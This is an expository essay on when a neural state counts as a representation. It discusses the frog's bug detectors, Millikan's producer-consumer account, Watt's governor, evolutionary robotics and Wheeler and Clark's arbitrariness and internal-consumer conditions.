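# When does a neural state count as a representation? The arbitrariness and internal-consumer conditions

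## Why correlation with the world is not enough

In neuroscience, a representation is activity in a nervous system that stands for something else, such as a place, a moving object or a goal. Researchers use the word freely. For example, Förster, Helmbrecht and colleagues imaged the midbrain of young zebrafish and described one part of it as representing the image of the prey just before the fish strikes (*Retinotectal circuitry of larval zebrafish is adapted to detection and pursuit*, 2020). Philosophers ask what has to be true for a description like that to hold. Michael Wheeler and Andy Clark laid the ground for one influential answer in *Genic Representation* (1999), and Wheeler developed it over the next eight years. On this answer, the activity has to vary with the thing it represents, which hardly anyone disputes, and it also has to meet two conditions on how it functions inside the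 animal.

### A cell in the frog's eye

A frog hunts by sight but responds to very little of what it sees. It will starve among motionless insects, yet leap at almost any small object that moves like one. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve to find out which kinds of visual event made each one fire. They placed a 14-inch grey aluminium dome in front of the frog's eye and used a magnet on the outside to move small objects across the inner surface.

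One group of fibres, the "net convexity detectors", fired when a small dark object, 3° across or less, moved into the part of the visual field that the fibre covered. (One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length.) The fibres did not respond to a change in the general lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark square, although they did respond to its corner. In another test, the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and the fibre did not fire. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object over the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. Lettvin and colleagues said they were tempted to call such fibres "bug perceivers".

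The fibre is less selective than its nickname suggests. Later recordings from frogs and toads showed that no single type of retinal cell is specific to prey, and that cells deeper in the brain combine the output of several types. Philosophers still use the simple version as a stock example, and it works well enough to introduce their terms.

Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* separates the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the physical state with causal powers, from its *content*, which is what that state means. In the frog, the vehicle is a burst of impulses that has a voltage and travels at well under a metre per second. The content, if there is one, might be that a bug is up on the left. This content has no voltage or speed, but unlike the burst considered merely as electricity, it can be true or false.

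A vehicle can be the joint activity of several neurons. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, give a toy case in which two neurons respond to two features of the world, X and Y. The first fires at the rate n₁ = ½X + ½Y and the second at n₂ = ½X − ½Y. Neither rate alone determines X, since a high n₁ may come from a high X or a high Y, but together they determine both features, because n₁ + n₂ = X and n₁ − n₂ = Y. Neuroscientists increasingly look for vehicles of this kind in populations of hundreds or thousands of neurons.

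The frog's fibre is tied to bugs by *covariation*, which means that states of one change systematically with states of the other. *Situated Neural Representations* (Piccinini, 2022) uses a probabilistic version, on which a state S carries information about a target T if S occurring raises the probability of T, that is, if P(T | S) > P(T). Most of the small dark things that jerk about near a pond are presumably insects, so an insect is more likely to be there when the fibre fires than when it is silent.

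The fibre's firing makes a bug more likely but not certain, and Lettvin and colleagues remark that any small moving object can fool the frog. Suppose the firing means *bug* and an experimenter drags a bead past the eye. The fibre fires and the frog leaps, but there is no bug. This is *misrepresentation*, in which a state's content does not fit how things are. Wheeler (2007), in *Traits, Genes, and Coding*, gives the example of a person whose "cow" representation becomes active at the sight of a horse. States that direct action can go wrong too, as when the signals for grasping a beer glass are active but something intervenes and the glass stays on the table. Wheeler (2010), in *The problem of representation*, reports the common view that an agent able to represent the world must also be able to misrepresent it. Egan quotes Fred Dretske's reason for this, which is that a system's ability to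 get things right amounts to something like meaning only if the system could also have got them wrong.

### What covariation lets in

It would be convenient if covariation were all there was to representation, because scientists can measure it. The trouble is that it is everywhere. Smoke covaries with fire, and the number of rings in a trunk covaries with the age of the tree. One might reply that these are outside any agent and that only inner states count. But a runner's heart rate is an inner state, and it covaries with her speed closely enough for a physiologist to estimate the one from the other. The heart beats faster because the muscles need more oxygen, and the faster beat delivers it. Nothing in this story requires the beat to stand for speed. (Sensory nerves do monitor the circulation, and perhaps some of *their* signals represent the pulse. That would be a further fact about the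 nerves.)

The probabilistic definition is also symmetric. If P(T | S) is greater than P(T), then P(S | T) is greater than P(S), because P(T | S)/P(T) always equals P(S | T)/P(S). So if the firing carries information about the bug, the bug carries just as much information about the firing, yet nobody thinks that the bug represents the frog's optic nerve.

Covariation also leaves no room for error. The frog's convexity detector covaries with bugs, but at least as well with small dark moving things in general, including beads. If its content is whatever it covaries with, then that content includes beads, and a frog that responds to one has made no mistake. Piccinini raises the same problem for causation. If a state represents its cause, then a state caused by a horse should represent a horse, which makes it hard to explain how anyone could mistake a horse for a cow. He adds that a state rarely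 has a single cause. Patterns of light, activity in the retina and impulses in the optic nerve all come between a flower and the final state in the visual brain. That state correlates with each of them, so covariation gives no reason to say that it represents the flower instead.

Wheeler calls the general problem *excessive liberality*, meaning that the criterion counts things as representations when they plainly are not. He first encountered it in biology, where people say that genes code for bodily traits. Genes do covary with traits, but so do many other things. Mississippi alligator eggs produce females at lower temperatures and males at higher ones, so the temperature of the rotting nest covaries with the sex of the hatchling. If covariation were enough, the temperature would code for sex just as a gene is supposed to code for a trait.

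Looser criteria do worse because they count too many states as representations. On one standard account, an adding machine computes sums if its physical states can be mapped to numbers so that the states for *n* and *m* together cause the state for *n* + *m*. A theorist could say that any state in such a mapping represents the number assigned to it. But Egan observes that such mappings are easy to find, and most philosophers want a stronger relation between a state and what it represents. Noam Chomsky doubts that there is any meaningful question about the content of the frog's "representation" of a fly. He uses the word for inner states that mediate between input and behaviour, whether or not they are about anything. Egan objects that far too many states will qualify on this usage as well.

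### How a counterexample works

These arguments all rely on the distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is *necessary* for being a representation if nothing can be a representation without meeting it, and *sufficient* if meeting it is enough. Being unmarried, for example, is necessary for being a bachelor but not sufficient, since unmarried women are not bachelors. Smoke and heart rate show that covariation is not sufficient for representation, because they covary with other things without representing them. They don't show that covariation is unnecessary, which would require an example of a genuine representation that covaries with nothing relevant.

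A thought about unicorns seems to represent them even though there are no unicorns for it to covary with. Piccinini leaves the representation of non-existent things to a fuller theory of thought and discusses only the simpler states that guide most animal behaviour. Almost all theorists agree that these simpler states must correspond to the world in some way to count as representations. Hacohen and Vishne find this requirement in practically all theories, including ones that disagree about nearly everything else.

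*The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* defends a set of features that are together sufficient for being a representation, but allows that other things may represent in other ways. A representation without those features is therefore not a counterexample. Wheeler holds that covariation and his two further conditions are each necessary and together sufficient, so his account could be challenged either by a representation that fails one of the three conditions or by something that meets all three without being a representation.

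Any argument that a criterion admits too much has a weakness, because it depends on knowing beforehand which things do not represent. Wheeler (2008), in *Minimal Representing*, rejects criteria that would count factors outside the brain as representations when the label is "unreasonable, extravagant, or explanatorily inefficacious" (the last meaning that the label explains nothing). Smoke is easy to rule out, but in disputed cases an appeal to what is reasonable may assume what is at issue.

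### Status, content and evidence

People who argue about neural representation are often arguing about different questions. One is about status, or what makes a state a representation rather than just a link in a causal chain. Another is about content, or what determines what a representation represents. A third is about evidence, or how a scientist could find out. Wheeler's two conditions are about status.

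Whether the frog's signal represents anything is a separate question from what it represents. Piccinini lists three readings that philosophers have given of the signal that guides the frog's strike: that there is a fly there, that there is something small, dark and moving there, or that there is food there. On the second reading, a dragged bead does not make the signal false, since the bead is small, dark and moving. Philosophers who disagree over these readings disagree about content, and they already assume that the signal represents something. Williams (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, accordingly places doubts about function before doubts about content. William Ramsey's challenge to show that an inner state does a recognisably representational job is a challenge about function in this sense.

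Researchers disagree about how cleanly a neural state's status as a representation can be separated from its content. Piccinini argues that the functional properties that make a neural state a representation also give it its content. Hacohen and Vishne think that the content of the representations neuroscientists talk about depends partly on what the researchers want to explain. If they are right, a complete account of status would have to include more than facts about the brain.

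A cell's responses are much easier to record than its effects. Mice have retinal cells that respond preferentially to moving targets, and *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* describes them as a type of "bug detector", much as Lettvin's group had described the frog's fibres. The same review says that these cells' role in hunting is still unclear. Scientists can therefore know what a cell responds to without knowing how, if at all, the rest of the brain uses the response.

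### Readers who understand nothing

What the brain does with a response matters because familiar representations depend on how they are used. A stop sign means *stop* and a fuel gauge shows how much petrol is in the tank only because people made them and use them that way. The word "burro" means butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish, and since nothing in its sound or spelling explains the difference, the difference must come from the speakers. Philosophers call such content *derived* because it comes from users whose thoughts already have content. Content that does not come from other states with content is *original*.

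Applying the same model inside the head, with an inner reader who understands the frog's signal, does not explain why the signal means *bug*. To understand the signal, the reader must have states of its own that mean *bug*, and their meaning needs explaining too. If it comes from a second reader inside the first, the same problem arises for that reader, and so on without end. If instead some reader's states have meaning without anyone to understand them, then meaning without an understander is possible, and the frog's signal did not need one either. The inner reader is also a poor explanation of intelligence. As Williams recounts, mid-twentieth-century critics, including Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, argued that inner representations would require little people in the head as clever as the person whose abilities were being explained.

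The regress does not arise if a part of the brain can use a state without understanding it. Lettvin and colleagues found that the fibres of each type end in an orderly sheet in the frog's midbrain, where neighbouring points correspond to neighbouring points on the retina. In a much simplified frog, each point of the sheet might connect to the muscles that turn the body in the corresponding direction. When a bug appeared, activity would rise at one point and the frog would turn towards the bug. The motor circuit would use the correspondence between position on the sheet and direction in the world without understanding what a bug or a direction is. Wheeler says such subsystems "are not really little people". A subsystem with a complicated task breaks down into parts with simpler tasks, and those into simpler ones again, until the parts perform only primitive biochemical functions.

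A computer that holds the symbol for "dog" should infer that there is a barking animal, not a meowing one. It does so because a programmer who knew what the symbols meant designed the processing to match. Brains have no programmer, but Piccinini argues that an animal's continual interaction with its surroundings plays the same role, because feedback from success and failure simultaneously shapes the signals and how the brain processes them.

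Wheeler's two conditions are meant to distinguish "use without understanding" from mere cause and effect. A distinction is needed because the runner's muscles also use the blood that the faster heartbeat delivers, without understanding anything. First, the physical make-up of the state must be arbitrary with respect to its job, meaning that anything able to carry the same information, in a system organised to exploit it, could do the job too. Second, the state must pass from a subsystem that puts the information into it to another that uses the information to do its own part of the work.

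## Consumers, symbols and the steam-engine governor, 1984 to 1998

Wheeler's internal-consumer condition goes back to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) tied the meaning of a signal to the needs of whatever responds to it. His other condition, that a vehicle's physical make-up is arbitrary, comes from the theory of digital computers. Philosophers could hold either idea without asking exactly where representation stops. That became harder in the 1990s, when Tim van Gelder argued that the mind might work like a steam engine's speed regulator, which he thought represents nothing.

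### What the consumer needs

Fred Dretske held that a state *indicates* whatever it reliably covaries with, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer indicates the temperature. To represent a thing, a state must also have the *function* of indicating it. As William Bechtel explains in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), a thing has a function in this sense when biological or social selection explains why it exists now. A state with the function of indicating bugs is in error whenever it occurs without a bug, so the account allows for misrepresentation, which covariation alone does not. Mandik (2005), in *Action-Oriented Representation*, thinks that a view of this type is perhaps the most widespread one in neuroscience. Researchers draw on it when they name "edge detectors" and "face detectors" after whatever normally activates them.

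Dretske found a hard case in certain bacteria for which oxygen is toxic. They contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards towards magnetic north, so a bacterium that swims north along it also swims down, away from the oxygen near the surface. If an experimenter reverses the field with a bar magnet, the bacterium swims up and dies. Whether the magnetosome has misrepresented anything depends on its function. It has if its function is to indicate where the oxygen-poor water is, but not if its function is to indicate the direction of the field, since it still points along the field. Selection favoured magnetosomes because they did both, so an appeal to selection does not decide between the two functions.

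Millikan looked instead at what happens after the signal. She distinguishes the *producer* of a signal from its *consumer*, and holds that the consumer's job fixes the signal's content. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the distinction to a monkey's alarm call, where the producer is the monkey that calls and the consumer is the monkey that responds. In "Biosemantics" (1989), her example is a beaver that slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger, which sends the other beavers to cover. Taking cover interrupts whatever they were doing, so it does them good only if there is danger to escape. Selection has preserved the response because there was danger often enough when a beaver slapped, so on Millikan's account the slap means that there is danger.

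A signal need not be right very often to count as a representation. Beavers are nervous, and most of the tail slaps they use to warn of danger may be false alarms. Millikan compares the slaps to sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although few ever do. Bechtel's example is an instrument for detecting radiation leaks, whose alarms represent leaks even if no leak ever happens and every alarm is false. This seems to be a problem for Wheeler, who treats covariation as necessary for representation, because the alarm has never covaried with a leak. But it would have done so if there had been any leaks, and he could reply that this is all the covariation a representation needs.

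On Millikan's method, the consumer in the bacterium is the machinery that propels the cell. It benefits only if the magnetosome pulls towards oxygen-poor water, however the pull comes about. The pull therefore means that there is oxygen-poor water in that direction, and this is false when the bar magnet misdirects the pull. Craig DeLancey points out in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* that the oxygen does not cause the magnetosome to point where it does, so a theory based only on a signal's causes would have difficulty assigning this content. Millikan's reasoning also favours *food* as the content of the frog's signal, since a frog gains nothing from swallowing a bead.

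It is less clear that the bacterium has a consumer. Dead cells also line up with a magnetic field, so the magnet seems to turn the bacterium as the wind turns a weathervane. The tail then drives the cell forward whichever way it faces. Nothing obviously uses the direction of the pull the way other beavers use the slap. The example helps to show what determines a state's content, but it is a weak example of a state that has content.

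One might also object that taking cover helps the beavers only if they have working lungs and water to dive into, yet the slap means only danger. In Millikan's theory, signals of one type also correspond to states of the world by a rule, so a slap corresponds to danger at about the time and place of the slap. Lungs and water are there whether or not a beaver slaps. DeLancey finds it odd that Millikan calls so simple a signal "articulate", but suggests that she has the time, the place and the danger in mind.

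Polo Camacho and Symons (2021), in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation*, observe that Millikan, unlike most others who have tried to explain content, grounds it in evolutionary history. This has a consequence that many philosophers find hard to accept. Suppose that a colony of beavers came together by chance, atom for atom like a real one. A tail slap would send them underwater just as fast, but on Millikan's account it would mean nothing, because they would have no ancestors that had gained by responding to one.

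Millikan's theory covers both what makes a state a representation and what gives it its content, and a philosopher can accept one part without the other. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, agrees with her that a state is a representation because of a function it owes to natural selection, but he explains its content by its causal history and by a match between inner and outer structure. Wheeler's second condition likewise uses producers and consumers only to settle whether a state is a representation.

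### Symbols whose shape does not matter

The arbitrariness condition comes from the view that thinking is the manipulation of inner symbols, as in a computer. In the simplest version, which Clark (1998) describes in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, the thought that John loves Mary is a string of symbols with separate elements for "John", "loves" and "Mary", and the system can handle each element independently. Wheeler (1993) notes in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* that this view is attractive because it could explain how a mechanism that responds only to the structure of its symbols can still process them in ways that fit their meanings, as a computer does when it gets from "dog" to barking.

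Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined what it is for a symbol to stand for something. In his definition, which Bechtel quotes, a symbol X *designates* a thing Y for a process P if giving X to P makes P's behavior depend on Y. For example, when a payroll program takes an employee's number as input, the amount it pays depends on facts about that employee. The same number may designate nothing for the program that runs the lifts. The process P is therefore something like a consumer, although Newell was writing about computers, not evolution.

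The definition does not specify what X is made of. One payroll machine may store the number as voltages, another as magnetised spots on a disk, and a very old one as holes in a card, yet all of them can pay the same salary. Physical form still matters because a machine has to be able to read it, and a card reader cannot read a disk. Bechtel says that the format of a representation and the process that uses it have to be coordinated. A symbol's form is arbitrary with respect to its content because a different form would work equally well if the reader changed to match.

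In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn argued that if states with the same content can differ physically in any number of ways, a purely physical description leaves out what they have in common. He concluded that psychologists have to mention what the states represent to explain why they lead to the same behaviour. Wheeler credits Pylyshyn with linking arbitrariness to representation.

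By the 1990s many researchers had replaced word-like symbols with patterns of activity spread over many simple units, and some were studying patterns that unfold over time. Clark calls this process "inner symbol flight". These spread-out patterns can be just as arbitrary as words. But once researchers had given up so much of the original picture, it was natural to ask whether they needed inner representations at all.

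### How Watt's governor works

Van Gelder's example in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) is James Watt's governor, a device for keeping a steam engine's flywheel at a constant speed while the workload and boiler pressure change. It has a vertical spindle geared to the flywheel, with two hinged arms that each carry a metal ball. When the flywheel speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the throttle valve, so less steam reaches the engine and the flywheel slows down. When the flywheel turns too slowly, the arms drop, the valve opens and the engine speeds up.

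Let θ be the angle between each arm and the vertical, and Ω the speed of the spindle in radians per second. The standard equation for the arms is

d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/L) sin θ − c(dθ/dt)

where L is the length of an arm, g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is a constant for friction. The left-hand side is the rate at which the arms' angular velocity changes. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the rotation, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction, which opposes whatever movement there is.

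The engine needs an equation too. Ge et al. (1999), in an engineering analysis of a machine with such a governor, use

J(dω/dt) = k cos θ − P

Here ω is the speed of the engine, J measures how strongly the engine resists changes in speed, k is a constant and P is the load. When the arms rise, cos θ falls, and so does the force that drives the engine. The gearing makes Ω a fixed multiple of ω, so each equation contains the variable whose change the other describes.

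When the engine runs steadily, the arms stay at a constant angle, and the first equation reduces to cos θ = g/(LΩ²). Firgelli's *Centrifugal Governor Mechanism* gives an equivalent formula for an ideal, frictionless governor. If the arms are 25 cm long and turn at 70 revolutions per minute, Ω is about 7.33 radians per second, so cos θ = 9.81/(0.25 × 53.7) ≈ 0.73. The arms settle at about 43°, compared with about 56° at 80 revolutions per minute. Below about 60 revolutions per minute, the formula has no solution, because a cosine cannot be greater than 1, and the arms hang straight down whatever the speed. Above about 60, an engineer who knew only the angle could work out the speed.

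### Does the angle represent the speed?

Van Gelder contrasts Watt's governor with an imaginary digital one. The digital governor measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. A separate component performs each task, and the components pass representations of speed and pressure to one another. Van Gelder calls such a device *homuncular*, meaning that it consists of little agents with their own subtasks. He thinks that representation, computation, step-by-step operation and homuncular organisation go together, so that "a device with any one of them will standardly possess others".

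Van Gelder argues that Watt's governor has none of these features. It has no separate stages for measuring the speed and acting on the result. He also contrasts the timing of the two governors, a point Wheeler discusses as it appeared in a 1992 version of the argument. The digital governor's steps can take any length of time, provided they are fast enough for the engine, whereas Watt's arms move continuously as the engine's speed changes. Animals also have to deal with surroundings that change from moment to moment. If a machine can respond to continuous change without representations, perhaps a brain can too. Van Gelder suggests that brains may be the same general kind of system as governors, without claiming that they are as simple.

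The argument depends on the governor lacking representations, which Bechtel disputes. He and van Gelder agree that a representation is a state that *stands in* for something else, so that a system can behave appropriately towards it. Van Gelder admits that the angle of the arms looks like a stand-in for the speed of the flywheel, but he objects that calling it one explains nothing and that the usual explanations of the governor never mention representation. Bechtel replies that the word doesn't matter. He argues that the flywheel's speed cannot open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put information about speed into a form that the valve mechanism could use. Someone who did not understand the governor would first need to be told that the angle registers the speed.

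Bechtel is right that the correspondence between arm angle and engine speed explains why the governor works, but this does not clearly make the angle a representation. A bicycle chain also moves in step with the pedals, and the maker put it there because the pedals cannot turn the back wheel directly. We don't need to say that the chain represents the pedalling to the wheel. Unlike the governor's arms, the chain delivers the power, while the arms only regulate power that comes from the steam. But they do this by pushing on a linkage, so the governor is at best a borderline case of using information.

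Van Gelder also denies that the angle and the speed are properly correlated. If the load drops suddenly and the spindle jumps from 70 to 80 revolutions per minute, the equation implies that the arms accelerate upward. At that instant they are still at 43°, the angle that goes with 70, and the valve is open as wide as before. The correlation holds only while the engine runs steadily, when the governor has nothing to correct.

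Bechtel accepts the lag but denies that it matters. Several steps may come between a cause and the effect that represents it, and for a while the representation will be partly wrong. On this view, the angle of 43° briefly misrepresents the speed. Van Gelder's premise is in any case too strong. Even while the engine's speed is changing, a larger angle makes a higher speed more likely, so the angle carries information about the speed in the probabilistic sense. The governor depends on this, because with a long enough lag the valve would always be correcting for a past speed, and the engine would surge and slow down instead of settling.

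Van Gelder relies most on the fact that the arms and engine continuously influence each other. In mathematical terms they are *coupled*, meaning that the state of each helps determine how the other changes. Clark's examples are ballroom dancers, who respond to and affect each other's movements, and a windsurfer and the rig. Van Gelder thinks this relationship is too subtle for the concept of representation, which suggests influence in only one direction. Bechtel sees no conflict, because a state can stand in for something and also help change it. When a driver looks at the speedometer and eases off the accelerator, the needle's reading helps change the car's speed, and the needle continues to show that speed. The needle has meaning only because people gave it one, but the example still shows that a causal loop does not rule out representation.

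The choice of mathematics cannot settle the question either. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) reinterprets the governor in terms of active inference, which describes systems as acting to make their inputs match their predictions. This description includes a "generative model" of the engine. If equations with and without such a model both fit the governor, the fit does not show which description captures how it works.

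The more serious worry about Bechtel's position is that it may be too liberal. He mentions fermentation, in which the presence of the molecule ADP carries information that the cell needs more energy. Fermentation stops when there is no ADP. But ADP is also one of the raw materials of fermentation, and a process that stops when an ingredient runs out need not be using information about anything. Distinguishing a process that uses information from one that has only run out of an ingredient requires a rule for what counts as using information. Wheeler's two conditions, later applied to the governor itself, are meant to provide that rule.

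### Standing in for what is absent

Van Gelder took the idea of standing in from John Haugeland, who meant something stricter by it than Bechtel does. In *Representational Genera* (1991), Haugeland considers systems that must adjust their behaviour to things that are not always present to them. A system can do this if an inner state guides its behaviour in place of the missing thing. To count as a representation, the state must also belong to a general scheme in which many related states can stand in for many related things. No representation is necessary where the thing itself is always available. A plant that turns its leaves to follow the sun need not represent the sun, because the sun guides the leaves directly.

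The governor fails this test, since the spindle never loses contact with the flywheel. But if it fails for that reason, the example shows little about minds that can think about absent things. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made this point in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), calling some problems "representation-hungry". Some of these problems involve things that are absent, as when someone plans next year's holiday. Others involve things that have no simple physical feature in common, as when a burglar looks for valuables. A governor faces neither kind of problem. Clark later accused the opponents of representation of a "Cognitive-to-Coping Shift", taking skilled, moment-to-moment coping as a model for thought in general.

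The best argument for requiring the object to be absent is that when an animal's behaviour suits an object that isn't there, something inside the animal must be guiding it. While a bug is in view, the frog's fibre is one link in a chain from the bug to the muscles, and a physiologist can describe the whole chain without saying that any link stands for the bug. Clark and Rick Grush gave a bodily example in *Towards a Cognitive Robotics* (1999). Feedback from a moving arm reaches the brain too late to correct a fast reach, but a circuit that receives a copy of the motor command can predict the feedback, and the brain can use the prediction until the real signal arrives. The prediction is not an effect of where the arm is now, so one can't dismiss it as a link in a chain that starts with the arm.

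Requiring representations to stand in for absent things excludes ordinary perception. Most of what neuroscientists call representation is a response to something in front of the animal. Mandik describes an imaginary creature with a light sensor on each side of its body. Each sensor becomes more active as the light gets nearer. The difference in activity between the two depends on where the light is, and the muscles use that difference to steer towards it. Mandik says that a sensor's activity represents the nearness of the light, although the light is present the whole time. The requirement would rule out his claim, along with the claim that a cat represents the mouse it is watching.

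A weaker version requires only that a state be *decoupleable*, meaning that it is designed so that it can be active when its usual stimulus is absent. Mandik cites imaging studies in which a brain region that responds to faces is also active when people imagine them. Activity there could then represent a face even while the face is in view. Much of human vision meets this condition, but the signals in the frog's fibre and the creature with two sensors do not, because they occur only in response to a present stimulus. A defender could accept that such signals do not represent, but then many neuroscientists would be speaking loosely when they call simple sensory signals representations.

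Absence does not seem to be sufficient either. Wheeler mentions a plant that turns to face where the sun will rise about an hour before dawn. Two colleagues told him that the plant must represent the sun, and he replied that its movements could be fully explained without a representation. Haugeland might exclude the plant because it lacks a general scheme of representations, but Wheeler worried about a wider tendency to count every internal state as a representation. He borrowed a counterexample from the computer scientist Randall Beer. The chemical concentrations in an industrial distillation column are internal states that affect how a company performs, but they represent nothing about the company. Wheeler sided with van Gelder in 1993, but he also said that cognitive science would benefit from a fully developed theory of representation.

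## When body and environment share the explanation, 1999 to 2001

Six years after siding with van Gelder, Wheeler joined Andy Clark in defending a modest form of neural representation. Their paper *Genic representation* responds to research suggesting that much intelligent action comes from complex interactions of brain, body and environment rather than the systematic activity of inner representations. A steam-engine governor had been only an analogy for such action, but the newer evidence included robots that navigated real rooms and whose workings researchers could trace wire by wire.

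### Harmless and troublesome spread

Wheeler and Clark use the term *causal spread* for the discovery that something depends on causes outside the system thought to be responsible for it. Much causal spread is harmless. As Wheeler points out, a C program is nearly useless without an operating system, but a programmer who learns this does not conclude that the program contains no instructions.

The spread is *non-trivial* when the newly discovered cause accounts for some distinctive feature of the outcome. An adequate explanation then has to include that cause, and Wheeler and Clark call this result *explanatory spread*. The operating system doesn't explain why one program sorts names and another draws circles, since both run on the same system. Temperature does explain why one egg in the alligator's nest produces a female and another a male. In vertebrate embryos, gravity and acidity help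 explain how cells that could at first have become anything develop into different types. They spread the contents of the egg unevenly, so the nuclei of the dividing cells end up in different surroundings, which affect their genes differently.

Whether a cause is trivial seems to depend on what is being explained. If someone asks why a program runs on one computer and crashes on another, the operating system may be the whole answer. So critics have to say which feature of the behaviour they are explaining before they can claim that the body or the environment explains part of what was attributed to the brain.

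### A robot that finds the triangle

Wheeler (2005) traces the threat to representation largely to evolutionary robotics. Researchers in this field score many variants of a robot's control system on a task, breed from the best and repeat the process, instead of designing the system by hand. *Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) describes a good example of a robot produced this way.

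The robot was a cylinder about 15 cm across that hung from a moving frame and saw through a camera pointed at a rotating mirror. Its control network received only the average brightness of up to three circular patches of the image. Evolution set the size and position of the patches and the network's wiring. The experimenters fixed a triangle and a rectangle of white paper, each 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high, to a wall. A robot gained points for approaching the triangle and lost points for going near the rectangle. The first generation came from robots that had already evolved to approach a single white target. After about 15 generations, some robots approached the triangle rather than the rectangle from all four starting positions.

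The best robot used only two of the patches, and nothing in its network recognised triangles. It drove straight ahead when the first patch was dark and the second was bright, and otherwise it turned. It often lined up with the edge of the rectangle and moved forward, but as the shape grew larger in its view, both patches became bright and the robot turned away towards the triangle. The triangle could also brighten both patches, but because of how they lay in relation to its shape, a slight turn darkened the first again while the second stayed bright, and the robot kept going.

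The network responds to two brightness levels, and its wiring alone does not distinguish a triangle from a rectangle. With the patches in other positions, the same wiring would presumably have steered the robot somewhere else. So the position of the patches and the robot's movement explain much of its ability to tell the shapes apart. The lighting also mattered, since some control systems that evolved on this equipment in daylight worked badly at night. But the same light fell on both shapes, so for this question the lighting is more like the operating system.

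### From spread to the denial of representation

A critic of representation can argue from such cases as follows. Cognitive scientists posit neural representations to explain why behaviour is flexible and suits the situation. In the robot, and perhaps often in animals, the body and environment produce much of that flexibility. But a state that represents an outcome has to specify it fully, so that someone could in principle predict the outcome from that state alone. Neural states cannot do this if the body and environment also shape the outcome, and it would be absurd to look for the representation in gravity or the shape of a leg instead. The critic concludes that nothing represents the outcome, and that scientists should explain it by the interaction of all the factors.

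Wheeler and Clark call the demand for full specification *strong instructionism*. Wheeler finds it in biology too, as in DeLisi's 1988 claim that the chromosomes of a fertilised egg are "the complete set of instructions for development". Some critics of genetic coding seem to make the same demand. Humberto Maturana, who helped record from the frog's optic nerve, wrote with Francisco Varela in 1987 that talk of genetic information confuses "essential participation with unique responsibility". They compared genes to a country's constitution, which is essential to the country's history but does not contain the information that specifies it.

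Kirchhoff (2011), in *Anti-representationalism*, makes a different objection to the argument. He thinks the demonstrations are too loosely connected to the conclusion to support a general rejection of representation. The robot, like the governor, shows little about tasks such as planning a holiday. Kirchhoff wants to keep representational explanation partly to distinguish what autonomous agents do from mere reactions to a situation. If he is right, the critic of representation could still be right about skilled action in the present, where Wheeler also hoped to find representations.

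### Genes as a model for neural states

Wheeler and Clark reject strong instructionism by comparing the role of neural states in producing behaviour with the role of genes in producing a body. In both cases many factors interact to produce the outcome, but some seem to play a special part in the organism's success. Wheeler and Clark try to account for both facts by appealing to the *normal ecological context*. In what they call *genic representation*, a gene or neural state codes for an outcome given the conditions in which it normally operates, without specifying those conditions, just as a C program relies on an operating system that it does not describe.

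Wheeler illustrates the idea with an experiment that Halder, Callaerts and Gehring reported in 1995. They transferred a mouse gene with a role in eye development to fruit flies. When they activated it where a leg would normally grow, an eye developed there, but it was a fly's compound eye. Wheeler suggests that if the gene carries an instruction, it is something like "build me an eye here". The fly's own development determines what kind of eye it is. Nobody could predict a compound eye from the mouse gene alone, so under strong instructionism the gene would not code for the eye.

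It also matters that the context is *normal*. Griffiths observed that if coding were simply covariation, the human genome would contain an instruction to grow only rudimentary limbs on exposure to thalidomide. Biologists do not describe the genome that way. If the instruction's content depends on what the genes do in normal conditions, stunted limbs are a failure to carry out the instruction, not part of its content.

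But the appeal to normal context does not establish which factor is the code and which is the background. Warm and cool nests are both normal for alligators, so the appeal does not rule out saying that temperature codes for sex and that the genes are part of the context. Griffiths and Gray deny any fundamental division between genes and other developmental resources. Wheeler agrees that nobody can simply assume an asymmetry between the gene and its surroundings, so an adequate account of coding has to produce one.

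Natural selection is not enough to single out neural states as representations, because it also shapes bodies. Kim Sterelny appeals to selection in the case of genes, arguing that a snow gum's genes exist because of the tree they help to produce, while the wind and snow that also shape the tree are just there. But in the robot built by Harvey and colleagues, a single evolutionary process adapted both the wiring and the position of the patches to the same task. If adaptation to the task were enough for representation, the position of the patches would represent too. Wheeler likewise finds the appeal to selection inadequate for genes. By 2001 he held that a neural state needed more than a normal context to count as a representation. It also had to be a source of at least some of the flexibility in the behaviour and meet his two conditions.

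### Representing the world as a place to act

If the body and environment do so much, the brain may need only sparse representations. Clark and Wheeler propose *action-oriented* representations. As Wheeler defines them, they encode the world in terms of possible actions of a particular kind, from the agent's own position. They also leave the context unstated, because a mechanism that operates only in one kind of situation does not need a description of it.

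Wheeler's example is Toto, a mobile robot that Maja Mataric described in 1991. Toto has no general concept of a wall. If its sonar keeps detecting something close by on the right while its compass bearing stays the same, it records that pattern, which serves as "right wall". It links these records in a network and plots a route as a sequence of past, present and expected patterns. The records can last a long time, whereas many of the action-oriented representations he discusses exist only briefly during an action.

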